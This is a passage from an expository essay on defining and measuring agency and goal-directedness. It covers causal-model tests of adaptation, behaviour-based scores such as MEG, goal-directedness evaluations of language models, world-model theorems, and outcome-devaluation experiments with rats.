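To make the definition precise, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* record what happens on one occasion. *Mechanism variables* fix how each object-level variable depends on the others. For the mouse on the ice, they are as follows:

| Object-level variable | What it records | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|---|
| D | the direction the mouse chooses | the mouse's policy |
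| X | the square where it ends up | p, the probability that it goes the way it chose |
| U | 1 if it gets the cheese, 0 if not | q, the probability that the cheese is on the right |

D affects X, and X affects U. Causal modellers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others alone. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country. Agents break this assumption. If the ice changes, the mouse's policy may change too, even though nobody has altered the mouse directly. The experimenter is looking for arrows like this from one mechanism to another.

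The timing of the intervention also matters. Suppose the mouse plays the game many times and can learn only from earlier games. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left in nearly every game, the mouse can discover this and settle on a new policy. This is a *pre-policy* intervention, which acts on a mechanism variable. If the experimenter waits until the mouse has settled on a policy, then carries the mouse to the left-hand square in a single game, it is too late for the policy to change. This is a *post-policy* intervention, which acts on an object-level variable. An experimenter who makes only post-policy interventions will never see a system adapt.

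If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q), because it can either go right when the cheese is there or slip left when the cheese is on the left. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, as before, the chance is 0.70. If q drops to 0.1, the chance falls to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, while choosing left now succeeds with probability 0.70. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned of the change will choose left instead.

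The advantage of right over left is (2p − 1) × (2q − 1). If the experimenter lowers q only to 0.6, right still wins by 0.55 to 0.45, so even an ideal mouse will keep going right, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it can't adapt. Changing two things at once can also hide adaptation. If p falls to 0.25 while q falls to 0.1, the mouse usually slides the wrong way and the cheese is usually on the left, so the two changes cancel and going right is worth 0.70 again.

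### Separating ends from means

The mouse's policy responds to the ice as well as to the cheese. But the mouse presumably cares which square it stands on only as a way of getting fed. To test whether a variable matters for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues cut it off from its effects and check whether the policy still responds.

To test whether the mouse cares about its position for any reason other than the cheese, the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to arrive wherever the mouse ends up, lets the mouse learn this, and then changes p. If the mouse no longer adjusts, its position was only a means of getting the cheese. If it still adjusts so as to end up on the right, it wants to be there for some other reason, such as a warmer floor.

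The cheese trivially passes the same test because, in this model, getting it has no further effects to cut. The experimenter can also make the mouse's choice useless, say by putting the mouse in a random square whatever it does, and then change q. A mouse that was choosing for the sake of the cheese now has no reason to change its policy. If the policy changes anyway, something other than the effects of the choice is causing the change. For example, the smell of cheese on the left may draw the mouse that way.

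A *terminal edge* is an arrow that remains when the experimenter cuts the effects of the supposed goal but disappears when the experimenter cuts the effects of the choice. In the mouse example, the arrow from q to the mouse's policy is terminal, but the arrow from p to the policy is not.

The result depends on which variables the model includes. If a larger model included the mouse's hunger, the cheese could turn out to be a means to relieving it. Saying that a system wants something "for its own sake" therefore means only that no variable further along in the model explains why the system wants it.

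### The discovery algorithm and its theorem

Kenton and colleagues turned these checks into a procedure that starts from experimental results and ends with a diagram of who is choosing what:

1. Take two variables. Hold all the others fixed by intervention, vary one of the pair, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat for every pair, in both directions.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, do the cutting experiments, and mark the arrow if it is terminal.
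3. If a terminal edge points to a variable's mechanism, label the variable a decision. If a terminal edge starts from its mechanism, label it a utility, meaning something that an agent values. Treat everything else as chance.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them.

For the mouse, the procedure labels D a decision and U a utility, and leaves X as a chance variable. If no mechanism responds to any other, the procedure identifies no agents.

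A theorem guarantees that the procedure recovers the correct diagram, given five assumptions. The most demanding, *best response*, is that every agent learns of any change the experimenter makes to the mechanisms and then picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Agents must also break ties in a fixed way, so that they don't switch policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Only decisions may have mechanisms that adapt in the way terminal edges record. The decisions and utilities must fall into separate connected groups, one for each agent.

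The proof shows why these are needed. It starts with a real decision that can affect some payoff. The experimenter first sets things up so that choosing 1 brings the payoff and choosing 0 brings nothing, and a best-responding agent chooses 1. When the experimenter reverses the link, the agent chooses 0, so the procedure draws its arrow. The experimenter then cuts the choice off from its effects. Every policy is now equally good, so the choice of an agent with a fixed way of breaking ties does not change, and the arrow counts as terminal.

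The theorem shows that the procedure will find any ideal optimisers in a system, but not that everything it finds in a real laboratory is an optimiser. Real mice forget, explore and get bored, so they aren't ideal optimisers. Kenton and colleagues give a weaker set of conditions, under which the procedure still detects every decision but may also label some other things as decisions. The model has to include what the agent wants, or a step on the way to it, and this has to matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter also has to make a change that is big enough to alter the best policy, in a way that the policy can respond to.

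The procedure sometimes fails even with ideal agents. If a robot and a human have exactly the same utility, it merges them into one agent. It can also miss an agent whose actions affect only someone else's payoff and who gains only from the other party's response, as a person making a threat hopes to.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation. To be sure that no arrow belongs between two variables, it has to try every combination of settings for the rest. With 20 two-valued variables, that is 2^18, or 262,144, combinations for each pair. In a discussion below his and his colleagues' summary of the paper, Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. That is roughly how fast the number of pairs grows, so it leaves out the combinations tested for each pair. Kenton suggested grouping variables together when the procedure would take too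 long. He expected that this would seldom hide the presence of agency altogether, though it could change how many agents the procedure finds.

### Designers and training processes

By this definition, the thermostat by itself is not an agent, because its rule would stay the same if the heater cooled the room. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. So the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and they count that larger system as an agent.

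Kenton and colleagues treat trained networks the same way. In reinforcement learning, a training process adjusts a network so that it collects more reward. A frozen network that has learned to go right won't change when somebody moves the cheese, but retraining with the cheese on the left would produce a network that goes left. They therefore say that the training process is an agent, while the frozen network generally is not.

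A plumber who picks out a rock to block a pipe would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock plus the plumber is an agent in the same sense as the thermostat plus its designers. Almost any useful object passes the test if we include whoever made or chose it. The experimenter therefore has to say what belongs to the system before running the test, but this doesn't make the definition wrong.

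Ryan Carey, who works on related causal models, asked Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. It inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He contrasted such cases with systems that adapt by themselves, which he tentatively called "proper agents". Humans would qualify, since they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again. "Proper" agency is more useful for separating choosers from mechanisms, because inherited agency is mainly evidence about whoever or whatever produced the system.

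Another way to handle this is to state how long the system has to adapt. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They treat agency as a matter of degree, and would measure how fast a system adapts, how well, and to how many kinds of change. If q falls to 0.1 and the mouse keeps going right, it gets the cheese 30% of the time instead of a possible 70%, so it misses an average of 4 pieces every 10 games. A mouse that takes 50 games to switch misses about 20 pieces, and one that switches after 5 games misses about 2.

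Frozen networks still raise a problem that a time limit doesn't solve. Consider three networks, all with fixed parameters:

- The simplest always goes right. It adapts to nothing.
- Another sees where the cheese is and goes towards it. If the cheese moves, so does the mouse, but the rule is the same as before. Reversing the controls, so that "left" moves the mouse right, exposes this, because the network now walks the mouse away from the cheese every time.
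- A third also keeps a record of its recent moves and what came of them. After a few failures with the reversed controls, it starts to choose the opposite direction.

Whether the third network has changed its policy depends on what "policy" means. The rule that maps the whole record to a move is as fixed as the parameters, but the rule that maps the current view of the squares to a move has clearly changed. The same question arises when a language model's prompt describes a change.

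The narrower meaning of "policy" seems better. Any deterministic learner, including a person if people are deterministic, follows a fixed rule that maps its starting state and entire history to its next action. If that rule were the policy, no deterministic system could ever adapt, so all of them would fail the test. The narrower meaning also fits Kenton and colleagues' repeated games, in which the mouse changes its policy by learning from earlier games. So frozen parameters are not enough to show that a system can't adapt. The experimenter also has to check whether anything else in the system can carry what it has learned from one occasion to the next.

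### Choosing the variables

The verdict also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct readings or doesn't. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility, because the designer would have drawn something else if people measured temperature on a different scale. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the readings instead makes it the utility.

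None of these descriptions is false. Somebody did decide to make that thermometer, and somebody wanted correct readings. But a reader who saw the diagram without the blueprint could easily conclude that the thermometer chooses its own construction.

The number of agents can also depend on how much detail we model. In a common design for reinforcement learning, one component, the *critic*, estimates the reward for each action, and another, the *actor*, takes the action with the highest estimate. If an experimenter changes what the actions do to the world, the critic revises its estimates, and the actor changes its behaviour only if those estimates change. A detailed model of this system contains two agents: the critic, whose goal is to estimate reward accurately, and the actor, whose goal is to take the action the critic rates highest. If we model the two components as a single unit, there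 is one agent, and its goal is reward.

This can have practical consequences. Kenton and colleagues note that someone might model the critic as an agent and the actor as a passive part. That diagram would show an incentive to predict the world but none to influence it, even though the system as a whole plainly tries to influence it.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that any verdict about agency relies on four prior commitments: where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Their example is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. Its behaviour alone won't refute the claim that this is its goal.

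Kagan and colleagues object that this view makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system. I think this objection proves too much, since the same reasoning would make a car's speed a matter of opinion just because it depends on what we measure it against.

Two experimenters who agree on the variables and on how to set and measure them should get the same results from the same system.

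Abel and colleagues are less convincing when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and some choices are clearly better than others. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use only variables they know how to measure and set, and to avoid pairs in which a value of one rules out a value of the other. For a question about the thermostat on the wall, a model that leaves out its designers is better than one that includes them. In the model without the designers, the broken thermostat fails the changed-consequence test however we describe its goal.

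### Can anyone run the experiment?

Carey's main objection was that real systems don't come with their variables sorted into object-level ones and mechanisms. To apply the test to an ant that joins a fight, somebody first has to decide what the ant's policy is and whether anything inside the ant represents the effect of fighting on its queen. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard agents are to identify than for identifying them.

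Everitt replied that repetition provides a natural way to sort the variables. Suppose a program repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and receives a payout. Its choice in the second round depends on what it picked and won in the first. If someone changes the odds in every round, the change affects later choices through the earlier payouts. An experimenter can therefore treat the odds and the program's settled way of choosing as mechanisms, and the individual picks and payouts as object-level variables. This works well for a slot-machine player or a laboratory mouse, but less well for an ant that fights only once and then dies.

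Roman Leventov, in a critique of Kenton and colleagues, raised a different problem with repetition, which is that people can change their policy after a single event. Someone who gets food poisoning at a restaurant may never go back, so the experimenter can't study individual visits while the policy stays fixed. Leventov also argued that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism separately from the variable it governs, the mechanism is just something the modeller has made up.

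Everitt answered doubts about practicality by saying that the experiment only needs to be possible in principle. He saw the paper's main value as making informal arguments precise, and didn't claim that anyone could yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents around them. That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but experimenters still have to work out how to carry out most of the test. Software is the most promising place to start, because a researcher can reset a program, change its simulated world and run it again thousands of times.

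Applying the definition can reveal a mistake even without a full experiment. Kenton and colleagues consider a system that recommends content to people. To stop it from manipulating users' opinions, its designers reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks. The system's policy may still depend on how it influences people if the designers built the user model from past data, because that data reflects how people's opinions shifted after earlier recommendations. Had people reacted differently, the model would have made different predictions, and the system would have learned a different policy.

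### What "aware" demands

Kenton and colleagues say that the mouse will change its policy if it is "aware" that the cheese has moved. They use "aware" to mean that information about the change has reached whatever sets the policy, not that the mouse must be conscious. Repeated trials are enough to give the mouse this information, and a person can simply be told.

This requirement makes a failure hard to interpret. A mouse that keeps going right may not have noticed the change, may be unable to learn from it, or may not want the cheese. Before concluding that a system can't adapt, an experimenter should find some independent sign that it detected the change. If the mouse looks left before going right, for example, it is less likely to have missed the change.

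When a cooling unit replaces the heater, the thermostat's sensor registers the room getting colder while the unit runs. This is good evidence that the unit cools, but a simple thermostat has no way to use it to revise its rule. A self-tuning controller might revise its rule, because it adjusts its own settings from such readings.

A system can also pass this test because its designers anticipated the change. Many thermostats have a switch marked "heat" and "cool". If an installer connects a cooling unit and flips the switch, the thermostat will correctly turn the unit on when the room is hot. It does so because its designers foresaw that change and built in a second rule for it, although we could also describe the switch as informing the thermostat of a change in what its actions do. The thermostat would still fail if, say, the unit heated the room in the morning and cooled it in the afternoon.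 Experimenters should therefore try several changes, including some that nobody is likely to have prepared the system for.

A trial-and-error learner can be aware in this sense, and pass the test, without representing what its options would lead to. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency but also requires that the system be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes. An experimenter can look for evidence of this in the system's first response. Suppose a mouse watches from behind glass as other mice try to go right and slide left every time. If it then heads left on its own first run, it can't simply have dropped a habit that stopped working, because it has not yet tried going right on the new ice.

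## Scores of goal-directedness computed from behaviour

The changed-consequence test gives a yes-or-no answer and requires changing the system's environment. Several researchers have instead tried to calculate a score from a system's ordinary behaviour. They start from Dennett's intentional stance and measure how much better we can predict that behaviour by assuming that the system has a goal.

### Agents and devices

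*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* explanation states which output follows which input. An *agent* explanation states a goal and predicts whatever would best achieve it. Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does, since the wish doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. The agent explanation works better for the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only maps positions to moves, but writing out that mapping takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. The paper puts the thermostat on the "knife edge" between the two, because "if the room is cold, heat it" and "keep the room near the set point" are about equally simple.

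To get a probability, they treat the two kinds of explanation as equally likely at the start and apply Bayes' rule. Let A be the probability that the agent explanations, averaged over the possible goals, gave to the observed behaviour, and let B be the same for the device explanations. Then

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + B).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in the square ahead and to its own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible fixed rules. An agent could be heading for any of the four balloons and could make mistakes at some rate. The table gives −ln A and −ln B for six paths, so a lower number means a better prediction.

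| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, at 92% |

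The last two rows show how much the result depends on which explanations are compared. The triangle that changed its mind counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. Without that, the agent figure was 92.1 and the device explanation would have fit better. For the random path, assuming that all four moves are equally likely gives 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either explanation, so the 92% means only that the device explanation fit less badly than the agent explanation.

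The list of goals matters too. If any goal were allowed, the goal of visiting exactly the squares that the triangle visited would "explain" any path it took. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising complicated goals. They face the reverse problem with devices, because a sufficiently general device could contain a program that works out the best action for a goal. They address this by counting the device's computing time against it.

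Neither remedy deals with accidental success, which Kenton and colleagues illustrated with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The triangle that went straight to the balloon was given a probability of about 99.9% of being an agent, but in this simulator the experimenter can steer the triangle through any sequence of moves. A clockwork toy that made the same moves would get the same score, even though it would repeat them if someone took the balloon away.

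### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compared the agent model with pure chance instead of with a device model. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much predictions of a system's behaviour improve when we assume that it is pursuing a given goal with some degree of competence.

The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. Given a situation s, a system that pursues U with competence β takes action d with probability

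π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect from d in that situation and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the better actions take a larger share, until at infinity the system always takes the best one. A negative β describes a system that tends to choose the worse actions.

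"Maximum entropy" refers to the reason for choosing this formula. Many policies achieve any given level of success, and this one is the most random of them, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. For a policy π, the score is then

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/k) ) ],

where k is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. For decisions that affect later ones, the expected utility in π_β has to take the later decisions into account. The term ln(1/k) is what we would get by guessing at random.

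In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best value of β makes the formula predict 80% as well:

e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so e^(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2.

The average log-probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, at 0, so it scores 0.69, or ln 2. (That β for the first mouse is also ln 2 is a coincidence.)

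Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels it out. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

### The thermostat's score

The same calculation works for a thermostat. Suppose its sensor reads "cold" half the time and "warm" the other half, and it can turn the heater on or off. Let the utility be +1 if the heater setting moves the room towards the set point and −1 otherwise. A working thermostat always chooses the right setting, so a model with a very large β predicts its behaviour perfectly. Its score is 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse's and more than three times that of the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. A thermostat stuck at "on" is right only half the time and scores 0.

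This means a high score can't distinguish choosers from mechanisms, though it isn't a problem for anyone who agrees with Dennett that thermostats have very simple goals.

If a cooling unit replaces the heater, the thermostat makes the wrong choice every time but still scores 0.69, because a large negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives systems a negative score when they do worse than chance. Under this variant, the thermostat's score drops from 0.69 to −0.69 and stays there, while a mouse with reversed controls could learn to bring its score back to 0.69. Comparing signed scores before and after a change would therefore distinguish the two in much the same way as the changed-consequence test. MacDermott and colleagues leave scores under interventions to future work.

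### CliffWorld

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row, and with probability 0.3 the wind blows the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

One experiment enlarged the goal area to make the task easier and scored the best policy for each version. Each policy got one score for the goal set in the task and another for whichever goal a small neural network found to fit the behaviour best.

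| Goal squares | Score for the actual goal | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual goal mostly falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the system is trying. The score for the best-fitting goal hardly changes. The best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that values only those squares predicts it better than the actual goal does. In the first row, the search found a goal that scored slightly lower than the actual one, which can happen because the search gives only a lower bound on the best score.

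In the other experiment, when one in ten of a policy's actions was random, the actual goal scored only 2.4, though the best-fitting goal still scored 26.1. This is probably because the formula treats serious mistakes as less likely than minor ones, while a policy that errs at random is as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. People don't err at random, but they do repeat some serious mistakes, so MEG could greatly underrate their goal-directedness.

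The scores add up over decisions, so their size is a poor measure of a system's sophistication. A thermostat that responded correctly to 100 readings would score 69, well above any score in CliffWorld. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as an amount of evidence, and a simple device can supply a lot of evidence by repeating the same behaviour.

The score has other limits. Calculating it requires running various policies in the system's environment, which may be impossible, and may become intractable in large environments. The score also depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be pointless. If the experimenter fails to measure what the system is aiming at, the score may be far too low. Two nearly identical policies can also get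 very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places.

### Can anyone measure it objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and several of their arguments use the mouse example.

If the cheese is removed, every route is equally good, so a mouse hunting for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese, it swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is zero in both cases. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in these cases, so all behaviours are *equally* goal-directed, and that the verdict on the black hole depends on what we mean by affecting a goal.

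MEG can meet these objections. If every action leads to the same utility, the formula for π_β gives every action the same probability whatever β is, so the score is zero however we describe the black hole. A score of zero means the behaviour is no evidence of the goal. For example, a hungry mouse in an empty maze may well want cheese, but we would have to put some in the maze to find out.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can separate any two of these goals by setting up a case where they lead to different actions, such as offering a hungry mouse bread on one side and cheese on the other. But other goals will always fit everything the mouse has done so far. This is a practical problem too, since in CliffWorld the wrong goal scored nearly twice as high as the right one.

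They also point out that MEG treats everything around the system as passive. When two mice compete for the same cheese, what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This is a serious practical limit, though it doesn't affect a mouse that is alone.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but it is weaker than their title suggests. Two researchers who agree on the goal, the actions and the environment will calculate the same score, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions openly. But no one can use behaviour to find a single correct description of what the mouse wants.

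### Trying and being able

A low score may mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first measuring what a system can do:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its capabilities allow − random result).

A score of 1 means that the system made full use of its abilities, however poor they are. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose that random pairs average 15 cm, that the model could average 17 cm by making full use of its measuring skill, and that it actually averages 16 cm. Its score is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

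The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would have built with estimates that good. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and none was fully goal-directed on this task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably measure again, and then started building without doing so. Models did slightly better when told to "really go for it".

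The method assumes that small tasks need less willpower than large ones, which Everitt and colleagues admit might not always hold. It also scores only the goal in the instructions, so a model that scores poorly may be pursuing another goal, such as brevity, that it learned in training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, was drawn to an object unrelated to its assigned goal of reaching a square on a grid. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. A score for reaching the goal would count those moves only as errors.

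Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that adjusting for capability could in theory deal with cases such as a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move. But the stone's best possible result is the same as its random result, so the formula divides zero by zero. The thermostat again scores 1 if its relevant capability is switching at the set temperature, because it uses this capability every time.

### Different beliefs behind the same behaviour

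Even if we know a system's goal and past behaviour completely, we may not be able to predict what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and whose goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. It has correctly learned that treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so it prefers treatment 1.

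Suppose the patients also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only two in five had before. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that agree on everything the AI has seen. Under the first, treatment 1 now cures 80% of patients and treatment 0 only 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%. An observer who has watched the AI treat any number of ordinary patients can't tell which set the AI holds, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

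Without data, the AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 could be anything from −1 to 1. The observations narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, and observations from several environments narrow it further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice. They also assume that the AI picks the treatment it believes is best and that we know what it is trying to maximise. If it is pursuing a proxy for recovery instead, the range widens again.

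### What success in many environments implies

Observers can work out what a system believes by watching it succeed in enough environments, though watching it in only one is not enough. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that makes the best decision under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

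The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its prediction. Suppose that an agent predicts whether a lamp is lit and gets a point for being right. Flipping the switch lights the lamp 80% of the time, but the experimenter doesn't know this. The experimenter announces that someone will flip the switch with probability q and otherwise disconnect the lamp. The lamp will be lit with probability 0.8 × q, so a perfect agent changes its prediction from "dark" to "lit" at q = 0.625. From this value, the experimenter calculates that the switch works with probability 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. By repeating this with other interventions, the experimenter can recover every causal relation that affects the agent's score, including those among variables that the agent never observes.

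The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and with random mixtures of them. It is told what has changed but is not retrained. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the agent's decision must not affect the environment, as in diagnosis or prediction, though Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this last condition. The theorem has exceptions, but only in environments whose probabilities happen to balance exactly. If the agent is slightly worse than perfect, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links.

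Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents whose actions do change the world. Here the agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of achieving each one is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The experimenter offers it a choice between two incompatible goals and infers from its action which one is more likely to succeed. If an action really leads to some result with probability P, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices is off by at most

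√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and a step on the ice that goes the intended way with probability 0.75, the error is at most 0.20 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps. The bound falls to 0.06 if it can handle goals of 101 steps.

This theorem assumes a deterministic agent in a finite environment whose rules stay the same. The agent must see the whole environment and be able to get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although random agents yield a less accurate model.

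Neither theorem applies to the thermostat, which has a single goal and fails when someone reverses the heater. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned anything about the probabilities in its environment. It can always pick the best action without its choices revealing how likely that action is to work.

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a world model if someone could work the model out from the agent's policy. The agent need not use a model when it acts. A lookup table with the right action for every goal and every history would meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem, so an experimenter could extract a world model from it, even though the table never predicts anything.

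## Behavioural experiments on animals

Psychologists cannot tell a rat that its circumstances have changed, so they change them and watch what it does. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a standard they first proposed in 1990. They argue that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief that it causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome. If a rat presses a lever because pressing brings sugar pellets, it should press less when it stops wanting the pellets or when pressing stops producing them.

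An experimenter should check for both desire and belief, because a system can have something like a desire without a belief, as a thermostat does. Its behaviour depends on the dial setting, which we might count as a desire, but not on what its switch causes, so it fails the changed-consequence test.

### Making the food unpleasant

The standard test of desire is outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced in 1981. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how it worked:

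1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the lever, some rats ate the pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings they ate fewer pellets. A comparison group had the same food and the same illness, but at separate times.
3. All the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. Those that had fallen ill after eating the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

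Each part of this design rules out a simpler explanation. Both groups had the injections, so any sluggishness or fear of the laboratory that the injections caused can't explain the difference between the groups. No rat was pressing when it fell ill, so the illness can't have punished the pressing directly.

Withholding the pellets in the last step matters most. If the lever had still delivered pellets, a rat that just repeats whatever was recently rewarded would have pressed, tasted a nasty pellet and soon pressed less. Without pellets to taste, a rat will press less only if it combines two facts it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now nasty.

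Experimenters often finish by delivering the food again, to check that the devaluation worked. *Stimulus control of habits*, for example, reports that after the pellets were devalued, rats pressed the lever as much as ever while it gave nothing, but pressed less once it delivered pellets again. A lasting taste for the pellets therefore can't explain their earlier pressing.

A rat can also fail the test because it hasn't yet discovered that its tastes have changed. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that learn to work for sugar water while hungry and are then made thirsty instead. The change affects how hard they work only if they have previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Similarly, Balleine and colleagues report that after a single pairing of sugar water with illness, rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again in the meantime. Robert Rescorla, however,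 found that rats pressed less even without this second taste.

This may be because the two laboratories were measuring different steps on the way to the food. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Half the rats had the injection straight afterwards, and the others had it six hours later, too late to connect it with the drink. The next day, with no sugar water on offer, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action and made no difference to the second.

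Balleine and colleagues conclude that an animal's last step before a reward is partly a reaction to food cues, whereas earlier steps depend on what the animal has learned about the reward's value. An experimenter who measures only the last step could therefore mistake a reaction for a choice.

### When an action becomes a habit

Rats typically pass the devaluation test after about 250 rewarded presses. After about 500 they fail it, and press as much for food that has made them ill as other rats do for food that hasn't, according to Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*. Psychologists call the overtrained behaviour a *habit*, meaning that the situation triggers the action regardless of how much the animal currently values the outcome. A rat can therefore press a lever by choice one week and out of habit a few weeks later, so a judgement about whether it is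 choosing has to be about a particular action at a particular stage of training.

Habit formation depends on more than the number of presses. Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form because an overtrained animal no longer experiences a link between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. The schedule of rewards affects this link. If every tenth press earns a pellet, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as many pellets. If a pellet becomes available about once a minute, a rat that presses 30 times a minute gets hardly more than one that presses 10 times, so it has less opportunity to notice that pressing affects its rewards.

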